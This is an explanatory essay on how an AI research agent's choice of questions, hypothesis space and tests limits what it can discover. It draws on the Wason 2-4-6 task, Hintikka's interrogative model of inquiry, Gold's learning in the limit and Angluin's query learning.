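# How an AI research agent's choice of questions shapes what it can come to know

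## What an AI research agent chooses, and what it means for an answer to be within reach

An AI research agent is a computer system that plans and carries out its own sequence of questions, searches or experiments towards a goal. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can also write code, search the literature and operate other software. *Autonomous scientific discovery* (Guo, Di and colleagues, 2026) surveys these systems and describes a common loop in which the agent reads what people already know, proposes an explanation, tests it, interprets the result and uses it to decide what to do next.

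The loop of forming hypotheses, selecting experiments, running them and interpreting the results is older than language models. Adam, a laboratory robot, did all of this without human help and could start about 1,000 new experiments a day, according to *Representation of research hypotheses* (2011). Its designers meant it for systems biology and functional genomics, whereas a language-model agent can study almost any subject that has a literature or a public dataset, so it has many more choices to make.

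### The loop in one system

The Agentic Scientist, which the company Sakana AI released in October 2026, does computational research, mostly in machine learning. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *The Agentic Scientist*. A researcher writes a brief, and drafting agents turn it into a starting program and an evaluation program that scores any attempt to improve on the starting program. Several workers then run in parallel. At the start of each cycle, a worker reads the shared memory and the other workers' conclusions. An ideation agent, which may read this material but may not run experiments, writes down one falsifiable hypothesis and a plan to test it. An execution agent writes variants of the program, runs them within a fixed budget and logs the scores. The worker adopts a variant as its new best program only if it is correct and scores strictly higher than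 the current best. The worker then shares its conclusions with the others and starts the next cycle.

The research involves choosing a topic, a question and a test. The topic is the project, which in this case a person sets in the brief. The question is the issue to settle within the project, here whether the ideation agent's proposed change helps. The test is a single run of one variant.

Systems differ in how much of the choosing they leave to people. Thakur (2026) explains in *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* that researchers using Google's Co-Scientist set the objective and pick which of the system's proposals go to the laboratory. The system in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) has a mode in which a scientist edits and selects the hypotheses, and an automatic mode in which the agent's own hypothesis goes straight to testing. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate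 the Research Question*, went further and let a coding agent write and select its own question, with only a sentence or two from a person about where to look.

Those sentences seem to have strongly influenced which questions the agent proposed. When the instructions named computer science as the field, two successive runs produced no candidate questions about societal problems. Fujimura then removed the field and added a sentence suggesting such problems, and 14 of the next run's 15 candidates were about them. Other parts of the instructions changed at the same time, so the added sentence may not account for the whole shift. Still, a person who lets the agent choose the question has usually already decided much of it by setting the topic.

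Agents now run tests well, but *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) identifies the hard part as deciding what to run next and which directions to abandon. The score an agent is trying to raise is not enough to make those decisions, and an agent with nothing else to guide it tends to keep refining its current best attempt.

### Questions, strategies and what they can tell apart

A question divides the possibilities into rival answers, and an agent that answers it learns only which answer is true. An agent that asks "Does this drug slow the growth of these cells?" and learns that the answer is yes still doesn't know whether the drug kills the cells or merely stops them dividing. A question can also leave out the true answer. "Which of these two genes causes the disease?" has no right answer if a third gene causes it.

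An agent's hypothesis space is the set of possible answers it can consider. If an agent can write down only straight-line equations, its hypothesis space contains only lines. If the data come from a curve, the agent will find the best-fitting line, and more data will help it estimate that line more precisely but will never lead it to the curve.

A questioning strategy is a rule that determines, for every possible record of answers so far, what to ask next and when to stop. To find a number from 1 to 8, one strategy is to ask each time whether the number is in the upper half of what remains, which takes three questions. Another is to ask "is it 1?", then "is it 2?", and so on, which can take seven. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) gives a laboratory example. After each measurement, the agent may measure another well (one of the small chambers that hold the samples), repeat a measurement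 if it can justify doing so, or stop because it has its answer or the budget has run out. People rarely write out a language model's questioning strategy in full. It is implicit in the model and its instructions, so an observer has to infer it from what the agent asks.

A truth is identifiable if the available questions could, in principle, tell it apart from every rival in the hypothesis space. Someone with a two-pan balance and no weights can find out whether two coins weigh the same, but not whether both weigh five grams or both weigh six, because every weighing comes out the same either way. Laboratories meet this problem in a less obvious form. A drifting signal may come from the specimen or from the instrument, and Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, state a condition under which no feasible experiment can separate two such mechanisms, even if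 each step depends on the results so far. Write M₁ and M₂ for the mechanisms and σ for a questioning strategy. If

P(record | M₁, σ) = P(record | M₂, σ) for every feasible σ,

then both mechanisms make every possible record equally likely, and no record can favour one over the other. The condition holds relative to stated assumptions about how the apparatus can misbehave. A new kind of measurement may break the tie: a reference sample of known composition, say, which would show drift in the instrument and none in the specimen. Identifiability therefore depends on the questions and the rivals as much as on the truth itself. An agent that gains an instrument may find that more has become identifiable, and one that thinks of a new rival may find that less is.

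### The hidden-rule game

A game devised by the psychologist Peter Wason in 1960 shows how these notions work together. The experimenter tells the player that the triple 2-4-6 fits a hidden rule. The player tries to discover the rule by proposing other triples, and the experimenter says whether each one fits. The rule is "any three numbers in increasing order", but most players first think of something narrower, such as "each number rises by two".

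A natural next proposal is 6-8-10. This is a compatible test, one whose expected result is "yes" if the current guess is right. Suppose the player proposes only compatible tests. Each of them has the form n, n+2, n+4, and whatever n is,

n < n+2 < n+4,

so each of them also fits the true rule and the answer is always yes. A player whose guess was correct would get exactly the same row of yeses. After a thousand such tests the record still cannot separate the guess from the rule, though the player may well feel surer with every answer. The triple 1-2-3 does it in one move. It is an incompatible test: the guess predicts "no", the experimenter says "yes", and the guess is finished.

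Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, put the argument in terms of sets, where H is the triples that fit the guess and T is the triples that fit the rule. Here H lies inside T, so the guess is wrong only on triples that are in T but outside H, and a compatible test never uses one of those. Some incompatible tests don't help either, such as 6-4-2, which fits neither the guess nor the rule. Klayman and Ha estimate that about one in six triples drawn from a large range of numbers is increasing. A player who proposed triples at random would therefore need about six tries, on average, to learn that the guess was wrong, and would have roughly a 16% chance of still not knowing after ten.

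The trap also lasts only as long as the player keeps the same guess. A player who happens to switch to the broader guess "rises in equal steps" may test it with 1-2-3, which fits the new guess, and so find out that the old one was too narrow.

Compatible tests are sometimes the only ones that can expose a wrong guess. Suppose the guess is again "rises by two" but the rule is "consecutive even numbers", so the guess is too broad. The compatible test 1-3-5 exposes the error, and no incompatible test can, because any triple that does not rise by two also breaks the rule. If the rule is instead "three even numbers", the triples that fit the guess only partly overlap with those that fit the rule, so either kind of test may expose the error.

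Klayman and Ha also argue that compatible tests are often better, namely when the thing under study is rare and the guess covers about the right number of cases. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, a guess about risk factors also picks out 1% of people, and half of those it picks out are ill. Examining someone the guess picks out will reveal an error half the time, compared with about once in 200 tries for someone it passes over. Compatible tests fail in 2-4-6 because the guess covers far too few triples and getting a yes doesn't reveal this.

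It is therefore sensible to choose the test most likely to prove the guess wrong, which requires some idea of what else might be true. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Failing to Falsify* that language models playing this game often favour tests that fit their guess, much as people do.

### Out of reach, slow to reach, or wrong

A player who can propose any triple can tell the game's rule apart from "rises by two". But a player who holds to that guess and proposes only triples that fit it will never find the rule, however many tests they run. The rule is within reach of a player who proposes triples at random, but finding it is slow. With a budget of three tests, that player is somewhat more likely than not to fail even to discover that the guess is wrong. A player who stops after five yeses and announces "rises by two" is confidently wrong, though every test seemed to support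 the guess.

These failures need different remedies. A bigger budget helps when the truth is slow to reach, but when the truth is out of reach it only produces more yeses, which may make the wrong answer look better supported.

*Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (Cang, 2026) found all of this in two current models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol. Each had to discover the equation for a quantity that depended on the settings of an experiment. They had 12 rounds, with two new measuring points in each. Along one setting, the quantity fell smoothly except for a peak covering 7% of the range. Cang made sure the starting data missed this peak. Across 32 trials with the peak in different places, GPT-6.1-Sol measured inside the peak once and never recovered the equation. Sonnet 5.5 measured inside it in 19 trials and recovered the equation in seven. Random points would have landed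 inside the peak in 82% of trials, and a simple routine that kept halving the widest unmeasured gap measured inside it in all 32.

GPT-6.1-Sol did badly by following the respectable advice to measure where the leading explanations differ most. Its leading equations were all smooth curves, because the ranking penalised extra parameters that no data yet supported. Their predictions were similar across the gap where the peak lay and differed mostly near zero. The agent therefore kept measuring near zero, even though the differences there were typically smaller than the noise in a single measurement.

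The peak was discoverable. In a larger set of 64 trials, Sonnet 5.5 solved all ten in which it measured at three or more positions inside the peak region. It often failed because it got a strong signal too late. It solved nine of the 11 trials in which a strong signal arrived by round 9, and none of the eight in which one arrived later. GPT-6.1-Sol would probably have gained little from extra rounds of the same kind. All 32 of its trials ended on smooth curves, which miss new data points by about four to five times the measurement noise, and in 31 of them it had no measurement from the peak region that could have revealed the error.

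This is one synthetic task, and Cang gave the agents no code or calculator. An agent that could plot its data might well notice the gap. Part of the failure also had a simpler cause than the logic of disagreement, which is that both models chose whole numbers for about four-fifths of their measurements. Neither ever measured inside the nine peak regions that contained no whole number.

### When the agent does the asking

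Human researchers fall into the same traps, but more slowly. *OpenScientist* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) reports that its biomedical agent took minutes to finish analyses that would take people weeks to months. The agent in Fujimura's study settled on its question in 33 to 72 minutes and produced a draft paper from scratch in 6.5 to 11.7 working hours. At that pace, a supervisor is likely to read the conclusions and skip the choices that led to them, and the number of papers can grow much faster than the number of people able to ask what each one left out.

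Researchers with different training tend to overlook different things, whereas many runs of one model may all overlook the same thing, as GPT-6.1-Sol did across Cang's trials. Separate runs can also settle on the same subjects, as Fujimura's did without access to one another. When copies of a model share notes, as the workers in The Agentic Scientist do at every cycle, one worker's mistaken conclusion can become the next one's starting point. Lange and colleagues provide an optional reset that clears the accumulated histories to keep old context from biasing later cycles. Agreement among ten copies therefore gives an answer much less independent support than agreement among ten different researchers would.

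Speed also has an advantage, because an agent that can run a thousand quick tests can use fifty of them in places where it expects to find nothing. This is how Cang's gap-halving routine found every peak. It is harder to do in biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative, as Zitnik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*.

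## The logic of inquiry: how permitted questions limit what can be derived

In the 1980s the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka developed the interrogative model of inquiry, in which an inquirer learns by asking questions and drawing conclusions from the answers. Hintikka treated experiments and observations as questions to nature, so the model covers laboratory work as well as conversation. Because the model uses formal logic, one can work out exactly which conclusions an inquirer loses when some questions are not permitted.

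### The game

Hintikka described inquiry as a game between an Inquirer and Nature, which stands for whatever source supplies the answers. Hamami (2010) sets out the rules in *The Interrogative Model of Inquiry meets Dynamic Epistemic Logics*. The Inquirer starts with a set of premises, T, and tries to reach a conclusion, C. At each turn, the Inquirer can draw a logical consequence from what they already have (a deductive move) or ask Nature a question (an interrogative move). If Nature answers, the answer becomes a new premise. The game takes place in a particular world, M, and the answers are true in M.

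Suppose a technician finds that a laboratory freezer has warmed up overnight, and wants to prove that someone left the door open. The technician has two premises:

- Either the power failed or someone left the door open.
- If the power failed, the wall clock stopped.

These premises don't settle the matter. The technician asks whether the clock stopped, and the answer is no. By the second premise, the power didn't fail, so by the first, someone left the door open.

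Mutanen's *The Interrogative Model of Inquiry as a Logic of Scientific Reasoning* describes two extreme cases. An Inquirer who asks nothing does ordinary deduction and can prove only what T already implies. If every question gets an answer, T is unnecessary, because the Inquirer can ask whether C is true. Real inquiry falls between the two. Nobody saw the freezer door, so the technician has to infer what happened to it from the answers to smaller questions.

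### Three limits on questions

Most questions have a presupposition, a statement that must be true for the question to make sense. "Who took the key?" presupposes that someone took it. In Hintikka's game, the Inquirer must establish the presupposition before asking the question. Without the first premise, the technician could not ask "Which was it, the power or the door?" The answer about the clock would still rule out a power failure, but it would no longer prove anything about the door.

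Hamami found a loophole in this rule. An Inquirer who knows nothing about the cause can ask, "Did the power fail, or did someone leave the door open, or does one equal one?" At least one of these is bound to be true, so the presupposition holds automatically and the rule no longer restricts anything. Hamami closes the loophole by requiring the Inquirer to know that exactly one of the possible answers is true. If the possible answers are γ₁, …, γₖ, the Inquirer must know that

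γ₁ ∨ … ∨ γₖ, and ¬(γᵢ ∧ γⱼ) for every pair i ≠ j.

The Inquirer can now ask the padded question only if they already know that the power didn't fail and nobody left the door open. Yes-no questions are still unrestricted, since "Did the clock stop?" presupposes only that it did or didn't. The Inquirer can therefore ask any yes-no question they think of and can put into words.

Another limit is that only some questions get answers. If a colleague has already reset the clock, the technician can't rule out a power failure, so the proof fails. Better instruments make more answers available. Hintikka's example was Kepler, who could not have formulated his laws of planetary motion without Tycho Brahe's more accurate measurements.

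The kind of answer available also limits what the Inquirer can derive. Mutanen discusses the assumption that Nature answers only questions about particular cases, as observation seems to do. Under this assumption, the Inquirer can learn that one freezer warmed up and then that another did, but no number of such answers implies that all freezers of that model do. An experimenter who measures how one quantity depends on another might not recognise which mathematical function produced the values, even with a complete list of them. More measurements wouldn't help then, because they lack mathematical knowledge.

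Finally, inquiry depends on the range of attention, Hintikka's term for the set of yes-no questions that the Inquirer considers at a given moment. Genot and Gulz (2016), in *The Interrogative Model of Inquiry and Inquiry Learning*, extend the idea to other questions and argue that it is critical for understanding real inquirers. If the technician never thinks of the clock, the technician cannot reach the conclusion about the door, even though anyone could have looked at the wall.

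These limits fit into one condition. Let A be the set of answers available in M, and let R be the set of answers to questions that the Inquirer is both allowed and ready to ask. The Inquirer can derive C exactly when

T ∪ A′ ⊢ C for some finite A′ ⊆ A ∩ R,

that is, when C follows by ordinary deduction from the premises and a finite number of answers that are both available and asked for. Shrinking A or R never brings a new conclusion within reach. It removes every conclusion whose proofs all need at least one of the lost answers.

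### Legal moves and good moves

Hintikka distinguished the rules that define a game from the rules for playing it well. The defining rules of chess specify how each piece may move, and someone who knows only those can play legally but not well. Hintikka thought logic textbooks had the same gap, because their rules of inference specify which conclusions a reasoner may draw but not which of those are worth drawing. In the interrogative game, the rule about presuppositions is a defining rule, while choosing the next question is a matter of strategy.

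Hintikka's main claim about strategy is that choosing a good question is like choosing a good step in a proof. Genot and Gulz explain why. A premise of the form "A or B" makes a proof longer because the prover has to work through both cases. A premise of the form "something is F" does so because the prover has to invent a name for the unknown thing and keep track of it. Each premise is also the presupposition of a question. The first permits "Which is it?" and the second permits "What is it?" An answer removes a case or replaces the invented name with a real one. The shortest route to the conclusion C through questions therefore matches the shortest proof of C from the premises and answers together. For example, a technician who sees that only the power-failure case is blocking the proof can look for a question whose answer could rule that case out.

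This result, the Strategy Theorem, is less helpful than it sounds, because the proof in question uses answers that the Inquirer doesn't have yet and must guess. There is also no general mechanical method for finding the route. In first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", every conclusion that follows has a finite proof, but the search for a proof of something that doesn't follow may never end, so an Inquirer who tries to finish the deductions before asking anything may never ask a question.

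Hintikka and two colleagues also proved the Yes-No Theorem, that whatever an Inquirer can establish by asking questions, they can establish by asking only yes-no questions. This is because the Inquirer can replace each question in a successful inquiry with a yes-no question about the answer it received. If "Who has the key?" brought the answer "Ana", the Inquirer can instead ask "Does Ana have the key?"

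However, this replacement requires already knowing the answer. Someone who knows only that one of 1,000 employees has the key can find out who it is with a single "who" question. With yes-no questions, it can take ten even if each one halves the list, and that works only if the source can answer questions about groups. Genot and Gulz give the example of Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates teaches an enslaved boy a geometrical proof by asking only yes-no questions. Socrates can choose questions that lead the boy to the proof because he already knows it.

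### The dog that did not bark

One of Hintikka's favourite examples was the Sherlock Holmes story about Silver Blaze, a racehorse. Someone steals the horse, and its trainer dies the same night, apparently murdered. Inspector Gregory suspects Fitzroy Simpson, who visited the stables that evening and left when a stable-boy set a watchdog on him. Gregory asks whether Simpson had a motive, an opportunity and a possible weapon, and whether anything places him at the scene. The answer to all four questions is yes.

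These are all compatible tests, because Gregory would expect a yes to each if Simpson were guilty. But all four answers could also be yes if Simpson were innocent. That would be an unlikely coincidence if the answers were independent, but they would not be independent if someone had framed him. The four answers therefore make Gregory's case plausible but do not prove it.

Holmes relies on the general premise that a watchdog stays quiet only for its masters. In the reconstruction that Genot and Gulz discuss, the reasoning comes down to five steps:

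1. Question: was there a watchdog in the stables? Yes, because it had barked at Simpson that evening.
2. Question: did the dog bark at the thief? No.
3. Deduction: the thief was one of the dog's masters, and so was not Simpson.
4. Question: which of its masters could have taken the horse? One stable-boy lay drugged and the other two were asleep in the loft, which leaves the trainer.
5. Deduction: the trainer took the horse.

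The third step is a short piece of logic. If Barks(x) means that the dog barks at x, then

∀x (¬Barks(x) → Master(x)), ¬Barks(thief) ⊢ Master(thief).

If Holmes never asks the second question, he loses the premise ¬Barks(thief). He can still prove that *if* the dog stayed quiet, the thief was one of its masters, but not that the thief *was* one of them. He therefore can't clear Simpson or identify the trainer, and nothing contradicts Gregory's four answers. Leaving out the first question would also block this proof, because "no dog barked" is true of a stable without a dog.

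Holmes had started with a mistaken question, "Who stole Silver Blaze and killed his trainer?" It presupposes that one person did both, which can't be right if the trainer was the thief. The mistake did no lasting harm because the question about the dog didn't depend on that assumption.

The model doesn't explain why Holmes thought to ask about the dog and Gregory didn't, although Gregory knew that it had done nothing in the night. "Did the dog bark?" is a yes-no question with a trivial presupposition, so the Inquirer can ask it without deducing anything first, and skill at deduction doesn't explain why someone would think of it. Genot and Gulz conclude that the Strategy Theorem can reconstruct Holmes's reasoning only once he has the question, and that finding such questions also takes ingenuity and luck. Adding inquirers doesn't guarantee that one of them will think of the right question.

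They see a dilemma here for teachers who want pupils to learn through their own inquiries. A teacher can guarantee that a pupil solves a solvable problem by steering which questions the pupil considers, as Socrates did, but the pupil may then learn to wait for the teacher's questions. A pupil without such help is free to choose questions but may never find the one needed to solve the problem.

### Questions and statements in one logic

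Hintikka's model treats questions and statements as different kinds of things. In *An Inquisitive Formalization of Interrogative Inquiry*, Hamami rebuilds the model using inquisitive semantics, a logic in which the same formulas can express both. In this logic, the meaning of a sentence is the set of ways it offers to narrow the possibilities that the speakers still consider open. "Someone left the door open" offers one way. "Was it the power or the door?" offers two and leaves the choice to whoever answers. A sentence is a question if it offers at least two ways and rules nothing out, and a statement if it offers only one and rules something out.

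Hamami therefore doesn't need a separate rule about presuppositions. If the speakers think something other than the power or the door may be to blame, "the power or the door" rules out a possibility they still consider open, so it doesn't yet count as a question.

The new version describes a conversation between an inquirer and several informants, each of whom knows part of the truth. Hamami proves that the inquirer can establish exactly what follows from the participants' combined knowledge. If one informant knows that the cause was either the power or the door, and another knows that the power never failed, the inquirer can establish that it was the door, though neither informant knows this.

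The Yes-No Theorem holds here too, and Hamami also works out how many questions the inquirer needs. With n informants, n + 1 questions are enough if the inquirer asks each participant, including themselves, about exactly what that participant knows. An inquirer who can't tell what the others know can ask every informant about every open possibility. If the subject involves k basic facts, each true or false, this takes at most n·2ᵏ + 1 questions. With three informants and four facts, that is up to 49 questions instead of four. Four are enough if everyone always gives the most informative answer they can.

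Hamami also gives an example in which a sensible line of questions fails. The inquirer wants to know whether r is true. None of the three informants knows, but their combined knowledge settles it. In one inquiry, the inquirer asks an informant which of p, q, r and s is true and learns that it is p or r. A second informant, having heard this, can tell that it is r. In another inquiry, the inquirer first learns that r is true if p is true and q is false. The inquirer then takes the obvious next step and asks about p and q, but the informants asked can't answer, so r stays unsettled.

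The theorem about combined knowledge holds because the inquirer may ask anything the language can express. It sets no limit on the inquirer's attention, so it describes what questions could establish, not what a particular inquirer will think to ask. The new version also leaves out deductive moves, and Hamami did not design it for questions put to nature.

### False answers and missing words

Hintikka used the term "pure discovery" for inquiry in which the Inquirer can treat every answer as true. Even then, a false premise can lead to a false conclusion. Suppose the freezer's compressor broke. The clock didn't stop, so the technician correctly rules out a power failure, but then wrongly concludes that someone left the door open. Every answer was true, and none contradicts the conclusion.

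The technician might discover the error by asking whether the freezer's door alarm went off. Someone who is sure the door was open would expect a yes and might see no point in asking. Genot and Gulz call this a control question because the Inquirer can already predict the answer from what they believe. The question about the dog was a control question for Gregory, who should have expected barking if Simpson was guilty.

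Answers may also be false. *On the Logic of Interrogative Inquiry* (1988) allows Nature to give a false answer when no true one is available. Hintikka's remedy was to let the Inquirer bracket a doubtful answer or premise, which means setting it aside, basing no conclusions or questions on it, and possibly bringing it back later. But the Inquirer still has to decide what to bracket. Gregory could have bracketed the assumption that the dog was a good watchdog and gone on believing that Simpson was guilty. Mutanen leaves such decisions to working scientists, who have evidence about how reliable their sources are.

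Başkent (2016), in *Towards Paraconsistent Inquiry*, objects that people who don't know the answer to a question can't know which answers to reject. This seems too strong, since one can know that a thermometer is faulty without knowing the temperature. Başkent is more convincing in arguing that an inquirer can learn from contradictory answers. The example comes from Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, a dialogue about Euler's formula for polyhedra (solids with flat faces), V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube fits the formula (8 − 12 + 6 = 2), but a cube with a smaller cube removed from its interior does not (16 − 24 + 12 = 4). One response in the dialogue is to reconsider what counts as a polyhedron, which someone who had set the hollow cube aside would have had no reason to do.

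Başkent proposes keeping both answers and using a logic in which, unlike in ordinary logic, a contradiction doesn't imply every other statement. Some statements in this logic are both true and false. The Yes-No Theorem then fails, because "yes" and "no" no longer cover every case.

The model also assumes that the Inquirer's questions use the same language as the premises. If that language can't describe a compressor, the technician can't state the true explanation, ask about it or receive it as an answer. The technician may consider more questions as the inquiry goes on, but only questions that the language can express.

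Real inquirers sometimes start with a question whose words they don't yet understand. Genot and Gulz discuss a 2002 study by Hakkarainen and Sintonen in which schoolchildren had to answer questions such as how cells and the circulatory system work. The children first had to find out what "cells" and "the circulatory system" were. Genot and Gulz argue that such inquirers have almost no premises to reason from, so what they ask next depends on what the wording of the question happens to bring to mind.

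## Mathematical proofs about what can be identified from which questions

In Hintikka's game, the Inquirer has to prove a conclusion, and answers about particular cases never prove a general rule. A scientist who can't prove a rule can still guess it, and can change the guess if the evidence contradicts it. Since the 1960s, mathematicians and computer scientists have worked out when this kind of guessing leads to the truth. Whether it does depends on which rules could be true and on what the learner may ask.

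### Settling on the truth without knowing it

The theory began with E. Mark Gold, who studied whether a learner could work out a language from information about it. For Gold, a language was simply a set of strings of symbols. The learner knows which languages are possible, receives one piece of information at a time and guesses the language after each piece. The guessing never ends. According to the abstract of Gold's 1967 paper in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, a class of languages is learnable if some procedure for guessing always reaches a point after which every guess is the same and correct. If gₜ is the guess after t pieces of information and L is the true language, there must be a time T such that

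gₜ = L for every t ≥ T.

Gold called this identification in the limit. The learner needn't know that T has passed, and may still expect to change its guess long after the guess has become correct.

Gold compared two sources of information about a language. One gives only positive examples, listing every string in the language at least once, in any order. The other gives labelled examples, listing every possible string and marking whether it belongs to the language.

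A small example shows how much the labels matter. Someone has chosen a set of whole numbers, and the learner knows that it is either a finite set, such as {2, 5}, or the set of all whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. With positive examples, a learner who always guesses "exactly the numbers I have seen so far" will identify any finite set but never the set of all numbers. A learner who always guesses "all of them" has the opposite problem. No learner can succeed in both cases, because an opponent can fool any learner who is able to identify every finite set:

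1. The opponent lists 0 again and again. This is a proper list for the set {0}, so at some point the learner must guess {0}.
2. The opponent then lists 1 again and again. The whole list is now a proper list for {0, 1}, so at some point the learner must guess {0, 1}.
3. The opponent moves on to 2, then to 3, and so on, each time waiting for the learner to catch up.

The finished list contains every number, so it is a proper list for the set of all numbers. But the learner keeps changing its guess forever, so it never settles on that set. The argument does not depend on the learner's intelligence, memory or computing power, so improving them would not help.

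Labelled examples make the problem easy. The learner guesses "all numbers" until it sees a number labelled as outside the set, and from then on guesses "exactly the members I have seen". If the set is {2, 5} and the labels come in order, the learner drops "all numbers" at 0 and is right from 5 onwards. Gold found the same contrast for languages. Positive examples aren't enough to identify the regular languages (those that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise), but labelled examples are enough even for the context-sensitive languages, a much larger class.

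A learner who asks "Is n in the set?" gets the same labels as one who waits for them, but chooses their order. Gold proved that this choice doesn't make any new class of sets identifiable, because the waiting learner eventually receives every label. But a poor choice of questions can prevent a learner from identifying the set. A learner who asks only about even numbers will never tell {2} from {2, 5}. Similarly, the models in Cang's trials never measured inside the peaks that contained no whole number.

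Even a learner who asks about every number in turn never becomes certain, because after any finite number of answers, most numbers are still untested. If 2 and 5 are the only members found so far, the set may be {2, 5}, or it may also contain 1,000,000.

### Questions that settle the matter

Suppose the learner may also ask "Is any number missing from the set?" and "Is any number above n in the set?" If no number is missing, the set contains all numbers, and the learner is done after one question. If some number is missing, the set is finite, and the learner can find its largest member by asking whether any member is above 0, above 1, above 2 and so on until the answer is no. It then asks about each smaller number. For {2, 5}, this takes 12 questions: one about missing numbers, six to find that 5 is the largest member, and five about the numbers from 0 to 4. Sets with larger members take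 more questions, so no fixed number of questions is enough for every finite set, but the learner always finishes and knows when it has.

Each of the new questions covers infinitely many numbers at once. Here they let the learner be certain of its answer, but they don't let it identify anything new, since it can already identify the set in the limit from the plain labels. Gasarch, Kinber and colleagues (1995) give a general theorem of this kind in *Learning via Queries with Teams and Anomalies*. If a learner can get the answer with a single guess by asking questions of the form "Is there a number such that …?", then a passive learner, who only receives labelled data, can identify the same answer in the limit.

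In the proof, the passive learner imitates the asking learner. Where the asking learner would ask "Is any number above 5 in the set?", the passive learner assumes that the answer is no, carries on, and watches the data for a number that would make it yes. If one turns up, the passive learner starts again with the corrected answer. The asking learner makes its guess after finitely many questions, so the passive learner has to start again only finitely many times. After the last restart, every assumed answer is right, although the passive learner can't tell that it was the last.

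### What the questions can express

Asking questions can also let a learner identify more, if it may revise its guesses too. Gasarch and Smith (1988), in *Learning via Queries*, studied learners who ask questions in a fixed formal language about a hidden set or function, and found that they can learn more than passive learners. How much more depends on the language. Gasarch and Hird, in *Automata Techniques for Query Inference Machines*, say the main theme of this work is that the less a language can express, the less a learner can find out by asking questions in it.

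The most ambitious target in this work is the class of all computable sets. A set is computable if some program can tell, for any number, whether it is in the set. The learner has to find such a program. No passive learner can do this for every computable set, even with complete labels.

A learner can find a correct program by asking questions that use both addition and multiplication. With these two operations, a statement about numbers can describe the steps of any computer program. The learner can therefore go through all possible programs in order and ask of each, "For every number, does this program eventually stop and give the right answer?" The learner can be certain that the first program to get a yes is correct.

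Neither this method nor any other works without multiplication. Gasarch and Hird give a new proof that a learner whose questions use only addition and "less than" can't identify every computable set. They also prove that adding questions about whether a number is a power of 2, or of any other fixed number, doesn't help. Such a learner will fail on some sets for which a correct program exists, even if it can ask unlimited questions and every answer is true.

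What a learner can identify also depends on the logical form of its questions. To ask whether a function ever takes the value 3, the learner needs only "there is", as in "Is there a number at which the function takes the value 3?" To ask whether the function does so infinitely often, it also needs "for every", as in "For every number, is there a larger one at which the function takes the value 3?" Gasarch and colleagues prove that a learner whose language has addition and "less than" can identify more by combining "for every" with "there is" than by using "there is" alone.

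Asking questions doesn't always reduce the number of times a learner must change its guess. Take a set W whose members are extremely far apart, and suppose the hidden set differs from W in at most three places. A passive learner can guess W and correct the guess whenever the data reveal a difference, which takes at most three changes. A learner that asks questions using addition and "less than", but may change its guess only twice, can fail. An opponent answers as if the set were W until the learner guesses W, then switches to a set that differs from W in one place and fits every answer so far. The opponent makes another such switch after each new guess, so the learner's guess is still wrong when it has used both changes. Gasarch and Hird show that this strategy, which resembles the one against learners of finite sets, works for any limit on the number of changes and for several other question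 languages.

A team of passive learners can sometimes replace one learner that asks questions. Gasarch and colleagues prove that if a learner asks only "Is there …?" questions and changes its guess at most c times, a team of c + 1 passive learners can succeed in all the same cases. Each member imitates the asking learner but reports a different one of its successive guesses, so one member ends up with the right answer, though the theorem gives no way to tell which.

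Asking questions does not always help a learner. In *Asking Questions versus Verifiability*, Gasarch and Velauthapillai (1992) consider learners whose every guess must be a program that gives an answer for every number, so that data can always expose a wrong guess. Asking questions lets these learners learn more if the number of times they may change their guess is limited, but not if it is unlimited.

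### Two kinds of question that work together

Some learners need two kinds of question because each kind makes up for a weakness in the other. Dana Angluin showed this for finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. An automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between states according to fixed rules, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. The learner sees only whether the automaton accepts the string.

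*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes a method that uses membership questions ("Does the machine accept this string?") and equivalence questions ("Does the machine accept exactly the strings that my guess accepts?"). If the answer to an equivalence question is no, the learner also gets a counterexample, a string that either the machine or the guess accepts, but not both.

Suppose the machine reads strings of a's and b's and accepts those in which the number of a's is a multiple of three. The learner might proceed like this:

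1. Membership questions show that the machine accepts the empty string and "b", and rejects "a", "aa" and "ab".
2. The simplest explanation has two states: the machine accepts until it sees an a, and rejects from then on. The learner proposes this.
3. The answer is no, with the counterexample "aaa", which the machine accepts.
4. The learner now sees that "a" and "aa" must lead to different states, because adding another a leads to rejection after "a" and acceptance after "aa". A guess with three states turns out to be right.

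The learner had no reason to distinguish "a" from "aa" until it received the counterexample. It then used membership questions to work out what the counterexample meant. Angluin's method always finds the machine, and it runs in time polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

With membership questions alone, the learner can't know when to stop, because any finite set of answers fits infinitely many automata. With equivalence questions alone, the learner could try every automaton in turn, but this may take far too long. *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples* notes that no method can learn all regular languages in polynomial time from equivalence questions alone.

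Nature doesn't answer equivalence questions, since no experiment replies "Your theory is wrong, and here is where." Angluin suggests a practical substitute, which is to test the guess on randomly drawn cases and accept it if it passes them all. If a guess is wrong on at least a fraction ε of cases, the chance that it passes q independent tests is at most

(1 − ε)^q.

A guess that is wrong on 5% of cases has about a 1% chance of passing 90 random tests. The learner has to run more tests for each later guess, because every new guess is another chance to accept a wrong one. The tests must be random, unlike those that mislead players of the 2-4-6 game, who choose cases that fit their guess.

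### Reach and cost

A truth may be possible to identify but take too many questions to find. Finding one item among 1,024 numbered items can take 1,023 questions of the form "Is it item k?", but only ten of the form "Is it at most k?" if each one halves the remaining possibilities. No method that uses yes-no questions can guarantee finding the item in fewer than ten, because nine answers can produce only 2⁹ = 512 different records, too few to distinguish 1,024 items.

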